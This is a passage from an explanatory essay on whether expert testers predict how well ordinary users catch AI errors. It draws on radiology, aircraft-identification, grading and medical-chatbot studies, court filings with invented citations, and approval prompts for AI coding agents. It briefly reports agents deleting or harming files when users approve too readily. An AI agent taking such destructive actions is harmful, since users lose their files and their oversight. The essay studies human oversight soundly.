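Experts sometimes follow AI advice that they believe is wrong. Two of Kim and colleagues' nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to order follow-up for an AI finding because of the legal risk, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when a report mentions such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. In signal detection terms, these radiologists' discernment may be excellent while their reluctance to object (c) is high. More medical knowledge would not help them, and a test that carries no legal risk would miss the problem.

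Some of this has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Experience may therefore protect against wrong AI advice for the same reasons that it helps a senior doctor disagree with a colleague.

### Why the studies differ

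These studies define "experienced" very differently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the top group averaged over 15 years of experience. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* counts radiology residents as more experienced if they have had over six months of breast imaging. Hedman and colleagues counted years of any clinical work, which is a poor measure of practice at the particular task, and they acknowledge that a doctor may work for many years without examining many ears. Kim and colleagues' top group had specialised in the type of image they were reading, which may be why experience made such a difference in that study.

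The AI's error rate also differed, at 30% for the later mammograms, 14% for the eardrum photographs and 43% for the X-ray examinations. Experienced people may notice sooner that a system is unreliable. If so, frequent errors would make experience look more protective than it would be with a system that rarely fails. None of these studies tested this by varying the error rate.

### What senior clinicians' results predict about juniors

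If senior clinicians represent expert testers before release and junior clinicians represent users after release, we can compare the studies with the three meanings of "predict". In the table, arrows point from results in the comparison condition to results with wrong advice.

| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced | Same level? | Seniors a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | Correct category, right → wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% | No | Yes |
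| Kim and colleagues, 9 radiologists | Healthy spot rated certainly clear, no AI → false alarm | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% | No | Yes |
| Hedman and colleagues, 259 doctors and students | Correct diagnosis, no AI → wrong advice | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% | No | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues, 94 radiographers and students | Correct judgement, no AI → wrong advice | 59% → 49% | 69% → 64% | Unclear | On average |
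| Leroy and colleagues, 21 clinicians | Correct decision, right → wrong advice | 69% → 0% | 56% → 67% | Too few cases | Too few cases |

In the mammography study, the most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the AI's wrong suggestions, while the newest corrected 20%. A hospital that tested the system only with its most experienced radiologists would therefore overestimate how often its newest ones would correct the AI's errors. The two groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, so testing them only on correct suggestions would not reveal this gap.

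The ceiling claim is much better supported, since the junior group did not outperform the senior group under wrong advice in any of these studies. But it holds only for group averages of final accuracy, not for how far wrong advice lowers accuracy. In the ear study, the senior doctors lost slightly more points than the students. Judging whether adding the AI does harm requires knowing this loss, although final accuracy is enough to estimate how many errors will get through.

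The studies provide hardly any evidence on the ranking claim, because each used a single AI system. To test it, researchers would have to give junior and senior clinicians the errors of at least two systems. The nearest evidence concerns which diagnoses are difficult. In the ear study, all four experience groups did best on acute infections, worse on normal ears and worst on fluid without infection, both with and without AI. In the X-ray study, when the AI was wrong, both students and radiographers were slightly less accurate after seeing its verdict than after seeing its heat map alone. The verdict always came second, so its effect can't be separated from the heat map's. These results fit the idea that what is hard for experts is also hard for others, but they don't show that a company could rank two products by testing them with experts.

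### From junior clinicians to lay people

The "inexperienced" participants in these studies were still professionals or training to become professionals. The beginners who read brain scans were qualified doctors training in radiology, and the medical students in the ear study had completed an ear, nose and throat course. The participants closest to lay people were probably the 23 first-year students in Rainey and colleagues' study, but the researchers did not report those students' results separately.

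The trend from 15 years of experience to one year should not be extended to people with none. On the three difficult eardrum photographs, students working alone were already close to guessing, so lay people could hardly do worse unaided. With wrong advice, the students were still right 17% of the time, so people who believed everything the AI told them would score only 17 points lower. On images like these, people with several years of medical education already lack most of the benefit of expertise.

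The reasons why experience helps do suggest that the ceiling would hold for lay people who had to judge a scan, because they would have no answer of their own and would not know what to check. They may not be more reluctant than doctors to overrule the AI, since patients don't fear being sued for ignoring it. Ordinary users also rarely read scans. They are more likely to describe symptoms to a chatbot and have to choose which facts to mention, which none of the clinicians in these experiments had to do.

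## Trained people and the public facing the same errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest comparison between trained people and the public. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of advice that was often wrong. The paper compares their results with those of 702 members of the public, matched for age and university education, who had done the same task. The public switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%.

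### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then classified ten more with a few seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. The 9.0% and 3.9% come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

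These percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

Even these figures understate how easily the AI swayed people. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted only those who had been right at first. People who had already made the same mistake as the AI had nothing to change, so the study does not count them as following it. The public probably included many more such people than the cadets did, since the public had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets.

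If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, we can estimate how they did with wrong advice:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any advice (practice score) | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 18% | 8% |
| Still right after wrong advice (estimate) | 34% | 69% |
| Share of right answers lost to wrong advice (estimate) | 35% | 11% |

On this estimate, the cadets ended up 35 percentage points ahead of the public when the AI was wrong. They led by 25 points before anyone saw any advice, and gained the other 10 by resisting the advice better. The cadets may have done worse under time pressure than in practice, in which case their lead was smaller.

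Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for practice scores. But a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of skill's effect. The cadets also knew more about AI, but neither knowledge of AI nor practice score clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

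The groups differed in other ways too. The public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, whereas the cadets took part in 2025, when chatbots were familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of hearing about chatbots' mistakes could well affect whether someone overrules an AI. Cadets can also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to take the exercise seriously.

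Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies disagree on whether domain experts show automation bias. They recommend that researchers report participants' knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI separately. The West Point cadets differed from the public in at least two of these, so it is hard to say whether training would help the public. Whatever the reason for the difference in errors, an estimate of the public's errors based on the cadets' results would have been far too low.

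### Were the cadets just as reluctant to take good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. By their count, cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. However, these figures include everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, and many of them must have been right already. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as failing to follow its advice.

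The same rough method gives a different result here. If accuracy stayed at practice levels, the cadets accepted correct advice about half the time when their first answer was wrong, compared with about a fifth of the time for the public. If time pressure left the cadets guessing, their figure would also be about a fifth. The cadets may have been better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

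The two groups also reacted differently to information about the adviser. Some participants read that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing", and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. A developer who tried such a label on cadets would overestimate how much attention the public pays to it. Paying attention to the label didn't help the cadets in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often.

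### Teachers with the answer in front of them

Much of the cadets' lead came from being better at the task. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested experts on a task that barely required their expertise. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's work with five answers, a list marking each answer as right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from a colleague or an AI. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave the grade they thought fair.

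When the original grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Their own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.58 points when the original was labeled as an AI's and 1.38 when it was labeled as a colleague's. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the original grade was too generous, the error was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

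A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been three points off. On average, then, teachers removed only about half of the error when the grade was too harsh and less than 40% when it was too generous, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting. Some of the remaining error may have been deliberate. In their comments, teachers mentioned making allowances for illness, learning difficulties and trouble at home, so a teacher who gave a 4 instead of a 2 may have meant to be lenient. The comparison between labels is more reliable because each teacher saw a randomly assigned label.

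The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons, because some of the differences may be due to chance. If the result for technology holds up, it is a problem for testing before release, because trained evaluators are presumably more comfortable with AI than most people.

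The experiment did not include lay people, so it can't show whether they would correct grades better or worse. The students themselves might do better than their teachers when a grade is too low, since a student who gets a 5 instead of an 8 has good reason to count the right answers. They might do worse when a grade is too high, such as a 5 instead of a 2, because correcting it would lower their own grade.

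### Noticing an error and acting on it

Someone can see that an AI is wrong and still let its output stand. Dong and colleagues measured these two steps separately in EduPanel, the study of teaching videos in which teachers caught 44% of planted errors. The teachers first scored each video on their own, then rated how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores and could revise their own. An error counted as caught when a teacher clearly disagreed with the AI's score. Teachers caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

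However, the experts changed only 21% of their own scores where the researchers had planted an error, and 17% where the AI's score was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

A teacher who has given a video a 4 and then sees the AI wrongly give it a 2 should respond to that error by keeping the 4. The low revision rate in this study is therefore weak evidence that experts notice errors and fail to act on them.

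A better test would let the wrong output take effect unless someone stepped in. Goulas and colleagues came closer to this because the wrong grade was already on the work and the list made the mistake easy to see. But they didn't ask whether teachers had noticed the mistake, so the AI label may have made teachers either less willing to change the grade or less careful in reading the list. The clearest evidence that people don't always act on a problem they notice comes from the two radiologists in the brain scan study who would order follow-up even for AI findings they doubted.

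The gap between noticing an error and acting on it can make a test misleading even if its participants are ordinary users. If participants only have to say whether an output is wrong, the test doesn't measure whether they would act. People who notice 60% of errors but act on only half of those would score 60% on the test and catch 30% in use. When an AI agent needs permission to run a command, noticing an error helps only if the person then refuses.

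EduPanel also shows how much experts' ability to catch errors depends on their field. One video explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of division, but the cell copies its DNA before division begins. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI spotted the mistake. A pupil revising for a biology exam might have spotted it too, so in some subjects users may catch errors that a panel of experienced teachers misses.

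### Users decide what to ask and what to keep

The cadets, teachers and aircraft-spotting members of the public all judged output that someone else had prepared. People who use a chatbot also influence what it tells them. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical cases, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

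The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the chatbots.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
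| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The 48% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users' answers contained one, their odds were 0.345/0.655, or about 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives the control group odds of 0.93, which corresponds to 48%. So people using a chatbot that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time did worse than people who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

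Information got lost at two points. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they had the full case. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot had mentioned one, the participant's final answer left it out.

The first loss was partly due to what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. The chatbots contributed too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

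The second loss is closer to what oversight usually means, because people had to separate good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could hardly tell which ones to keep.

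A few people did check well. One held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

This experiment casts doubt on the ranking claim as well as the level claim. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%. When people used the models, neither group's results differed significantly from the control group's. Choosing GPT-4o for its 16-point lead would have given users little or no benefit.

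In the same study, AI models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than real people did.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using three models that are far behind today's. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users will benefit. A model that asked about missing symptoms could get a fuller description from users, and one that gave fewer and better suggestions could make it easier for them to choose the right one. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people do with current chatbots. Information can still get lost at both steps, though, because a person still has to describe the problem and decide what to believe.

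### False citations in court

Outside experiments, lawyers and lay people face the same kind of AI error when they prepare court filings. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and people cite them to judges. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

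Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reported a few days earlier that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, which is about a third. Their share was slightly larger in the United States, about 40% of 1,058 cases by the start of June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Legal training doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a false citation. Lawyers account for fewer cases in the database, but this doesn't show that they check better, because the database doesn't record how many AI-assisted documents each group files. If lawyers account for 800 cases and people without lawyers for about 1,530, the two groups let false citations through at the same rate when people without lawyers file 1.9 times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers do. If they file three times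 as many, lawyers let false citations through more often.

According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, a Stanford team found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two Californian counties. This gives some idea of how common AI-assisted filings are, but not of how many contained false citations before anyone checked.

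Without that number, nobody can calculate a catch rate for either group. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits invented cases that a lawyer finds and deletes from a draft, as well as false citations that both the judge and the other side overlook. Nearly every entry is an error that one person missed and another caught. If opponents and judges check some people's filings more closely than others', that will also affect the split.

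The line between trained people and the public is not always clear. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who had once worked for Donald Trump, used Google's chatbot Bard to look for cases to support his request to end his court supervision early. He thought Bard was a powerful search engine and passed three invented cases to his own lawyer, who put them in a court filing. Cohen and his lawyer each misunderstood who was supposed to check the cases, and another of Cohen's lawyers discovered the mistake. Charlotin's database lists the incident under people representing themselves, although a practising lawyer filed the document.

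False citations are also a poor test of expertise, because anyone can check whether a case exists, for example on a free website that Hicks describes. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires careful reading, and recognising that an AI has conceded a point unnecessarily requires a lawyer who knows the client. Lawyers may have a much larger advantage over lay people in catching these errors. Courts are also more likely to overlook them, so the database probably misses more of them.

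The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, the count could fall without anyone checking their citations more carefully.

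## Do people check as carefully in use as in a test?

The comparisons so far were between different people, but the same expert may also check differently in a test and at work. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, because radiologists read the same kind of image in both settings and later diagnoses show which women had cancer.

Reading mammograms is like checking an AI's answers in that both mean searching mostly sound material for a few faults, though the tasks differ in other ways. We can use the same measures as before if we treat a mammogram from a woman with cancer as a wrong output and one from a healthy woman as a sound output. The catch rate is then the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls for more tests, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy women recalled.

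### Mammography software before and after approval

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The software had done well on selected sets of mammograms, and radiologists seemed to have plenty of room to improve. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (Brem, Baum and colleagues, 2003), three radiologists re-examined 377 mammograms that had been read as normal or harmless 9 to 24 months before the woman was diagnosed with cancer. In 177 of them, the radiologists wanted more tests on the spot where the cancer later appeared.

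In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without detection software. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose cancer was found between screenings. With the software, the radiologists recalled 42.1% of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%. The software made them more willing to recall women but barely better at telling which women to recall. Calculated from these rates, discernment (d′) was 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it, while reluctance to object (c) fell from 0.71 to 0.45.

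An average can also hide worse performance by some people. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

By 2008, radiologists were using the software for about three quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Records from routine screening cover 43 centres in three states, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Those seven then recalled more healthy women and performed 20% more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of cancers they caught rose by 3.6 percentage points, which could be chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer.

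A larger set of records covers 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so lack of practice does not explain the result. The 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have used it for harder cases, so this does not prove that the software made them miss cancers.

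The table also includes a recent Swedish trial of newer AI, discussed below. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the two rates.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 19 radiologists, no software | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Same test, with software | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Seven US centres, before software | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
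| Same centres, after | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| US screening 2003–2009, no software | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| US screening 2003–2009, with software | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| Swedish trial, two readers | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| Swedish trial, with newer AI | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

The catch rates in the test are much lower than in routine screening because the test used cancers that screening had already missed, so it is more useful to compare the rows with and without software. In both the test and the seven centres, the software lowered c and left d′ almost unchanged. Someone who looked at both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate in the test could therefore have predicted roughly what would happen at those centres. But across all 43 centres, overall accuracy was lower where radiologists used the software, after adjustment for differences between patients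 and radiologists.

In the later records, even the tendency to recall more women had disappeared. One plausible reason is that a mark was much less likely to be on a cancer in practice than in tests. In the test with 19 radiologists, about one mark in 20 was on a cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one, so they had to dismiss almost all of them. A radiologist who does this every day may stop thinking much about the marks, yet still feel reassured when a spot has no mark. Radiologists have also overlooked visible cancers more often when the software failed to mark them.

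### Newer AI in real screening

Newer AI has done better. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Another 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 under the usual method. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

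Unlike the older software, the AI raised the catch rate without raising the false alarm rate, so d′ increased. The evidence is also better, because the trial took place in real screening and randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading.

However, the trial measured the effect of the whole arrangement, which also changed how much reading the radiologists did. It did not measure how often they caught the AI's mistakes. They may have caught few, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and still found more cancers overall because the AI was usually right. A good result for people and AI together is therefore weak evidence that the people are checking well.

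### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

Even without new software, a radiologist may read differently in a study than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists did better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory. A company that relied on the laboratory results would have underestimated their performance in the clinic.

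In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported on in the previous five years. They tended to find more of the cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that the readers in the earlier study did worse in the laboratory because they had computer-aided detection only in the clinic. Readers in the 2013 study had the same information in both settings, except in one test condition that left out the woman's earlier mammograms. Test decisions matched clinical ones least well in that condition.

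The way Soh and colleagues chose the mammograms may explain some of the apparent improvement. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. But missed cancers were so rare that five of the ten readers had fewer than ten, even over five years. The sets therefore overrepresented each reader's misses. Readers would probably have caught some of these on a second attempt even without looking more carefully.

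Together, the two studies suggest that a test can underestimate how well people check when it leaves out information they normally have. Neither study settles whether people check better in tests than in use.

Test scores are also poor at identifying which radiologists do best at work. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 radiologists' test scores with their clinical records, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For tests with 15 cancers that were harder to find, the correlation was 0.46 for the share of cancers caught and 0.24 for the share of healthy women correctly cleared. For tests with 30 cancers among 109 mammograms, both correlations were close to zero.

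Chance lowers these correlations, because the average radiologist in the comparison had read only 26 mammograms with cancer in the clinic over three years. A radiologist with a true catch rate of 87% would score below 80% or above 94% on about a quarter of such samples. Even so, the tests with fewer and harder cancers, which were more like real screening, better predicted performance in the clinic. A company that chooses its best checkers by their scores on a test with many errors to catch may be choosing the wrong people.

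Group averages matched better than individual results. Radiologists in the tests caught 72% to 83% of the cancers. In the clinic, mostly different radiologists had caught 73% to 83% on the same mammograms. A test can therefore roughly predict the average catch rate even if it predicts little about individuals.

### When faults are rare

Researchers put many faults in tests so that they have something to measure, whereas in ordinary use most outputs may be sound.

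People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *rare-target effect* or *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that demonstrated it. Participants searched images for a target and missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

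Missing rare targets in a visual search is different from the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display that Bainbridge described. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older vigilance studies used signals that appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. In a visual search, the image stays on the screen until the person decides to move on. People still miss rare targets, partly because they need stronger evidence before reporting one and partly because they stop looking sooner. Someone who has answered "nothing there" many times may also press the same button again by mistake.

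Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to professionals at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of 14 breast radiologists at a large US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half showed cancer.

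The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed at work was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The cancers were therefore visible to experts, but the experts at work had either not seen them or not thought them worth reporting.

The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be chance. Taken at face value, the figures give a threshold (c) of 0.16 at work and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a discernment (d′) of 1.37 at work and 1.79 in the laboratory. If only the radiologists' threshold had changed, they would have missed about 23% of the cancers at work. The remaining seven percentage points of the miss rate would come from lower discernment, perhaps because they stopped looking sooner. This split is rough because there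 were only 50 cancers.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancer was. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test at the true rate would require thousands of healthy mammograms. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

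An invented example shows how much a change of threshold could matter for AI outputs. Suppose an expert's d′ is 2.12 both in a test and at work, but c rises from 0.22 in the test to 1.0 at work because errors are rarer there. The expert checks 10,000 outputs at work, 100 of which (1%) are wrong.

| Invented example | With the test threshold (c = 0.22) | With the work threshold (c = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
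| Catch rate | 80% | 52% |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 20 | 48 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Sound outputs rejected | About 990 | About 195 |

The expert is just as good as in the test at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, but lets through more than twice as many errors. The higher threshold may still be sensible, because with the test's lower one, more than nine objections in ten would be mistaken, and colleagues might soon ignore them. By the earlier rule for the best threshold, a c of 1.0 is right if a missed error is about 12 times as bad as a needless objection. If it is about 60 times as bad, the expert should keep the test threshold.

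One possible remedy is to plant extra faults in people's normal work so that they keep expecting them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this in experiments with a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in the second experiment false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and people became no better at telling targets from harmless images. Planted faults may still be worthwhile where missing an error would do serious harm.

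The same problem affects many experiments on oversight of AI, because the AI in them was wrong so often. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, the catch rates from these studies are probably too high for systems that fail one time in a hundred. After 99 good answers in a row, a person seems to have little reason to check the next one, unlike someone who has just caught the AI in several mistakes.

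### Pressure, habit and consequences

People's time and attention also differ between work and a test. Soh and colleagues set no time limit, and a tester can usually concentrate on the task. The effects of time pressure in Rosbach and colleagues' study and of competing tasks in Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggest that people will catch fewer errors at work than in a quiet test. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions for hours may also become less careful.

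In the American screening records, the effects of the older software did not change significantly from month to month at the seven centres that used it, which had done so for an average of 18 months. But the software made false marks on most mammograms, which constantly reminded radiologists not to trust it. The records therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a system is right for months on end, which is the case that worried Bainbridge.

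People may also check more carefully when they know somebody is watching. Soh and colleagues could not rule this out as a reason for the higher catch rates in their test. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had agreed to take part, and they found out that a case had been added whenever they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. If knowing about the study made them more careful at work, radiologists who are not in any study may miss even more than 30% of such cancers.

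Real consequences might make people more careful at work than in a test. Gur and colleagues' results fit this idea, although the extra information in the clinic may be the better explanation. In Evans and colleagues' study, the additional misses occurred even though the patients were real. Neither study changed the consequences while keeping everything else the same, so it remains unknown how much real consequences affect how carefully people check.

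Consequences can affect the threshold, though. Before they had the software, the seven American centres had a c of 0.22, the same as the invented expert in the test, although only about five in 1,000 of their mammograms came from women with cancer. Rarity had not made these radiologists very reluctant to recall women, presumably because missing a cancer is so serious. In the Swedish trial, where each mammogram had two readers, c was 0.77 under the usual method. The American and Swedish figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but they show that two screening programmes can set very different thresholds for the same rare disease.

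Whether people flag more or fewer cases in use than in a test depends on which mistake gets them into trouble. Legal risk, which worried two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists, makes false alarms more likely. But the recall limits suggested in Australia's screening standards, 10% of women at their first screening and 5% at later ones, discourage radiologists from reporting doubtful cases. An employee who checks an AI's letters against a daily quota also has a reason to let doubtful ones pass. A parent with a sick child has a much stronger reason to check than a paid tester, but may not know how.

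### What this means for expert tests

In Evans and colleagues' study, experts caught 88% of faults in a laboratory but only 70% at work, so the laboratory result was a poor estimate of even those experts' catch rate at work. Predicting ordinary users' catch rate from expert tests therefore has to allow for the difference between the test and everyday use as well as the difference between experts and users. Tests with ordinary users also differ from everyday use. For example, a test with parents instead of pharmacists would still be unrealistic if half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

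If testers lack information that people have in use, the test may instead underestimate both experts and users. The experts' result is then not even a reliable upper limit on how well users will do. A developer can avoid this fairly easily by giving testers the information users will have. Making faults as rare as they are in use takes much more work. A test needs 5,000 outputs to include 50 wrong ones at a rate of 1%, and one person would need 150 hours to check them at the pace of Evans and colleagues' laboratory readers.

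Evans and colleagues avoided that cost by adding test cases to work the radiologists were doing anyway. They think hospitals could use the method routinely to monitor how well radiologists read. A company could do something similar with its own staff who check AI outputs, as long as it intercepts every planted error before anyone acts on it.

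## Approving the actions of AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent can use tools to act by itself, for example by running code or sending messages. It may delete files while tidying a folder or spend money while booking a trip.

Many agents ask the user for approval before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user sees the command and approves or refuses it. A dangerous command runs if the user approves it, so the user is the safeguard. Asking each time also splits oversight into dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day, nearly all about harmless commands.

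Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people have clicked through so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for an informed decision. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any code, and reading the prompt more closely would not reveal what that code does.

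### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Evans and colleagues hid extra cancers among radiologists' everyday cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar experiment with approval prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

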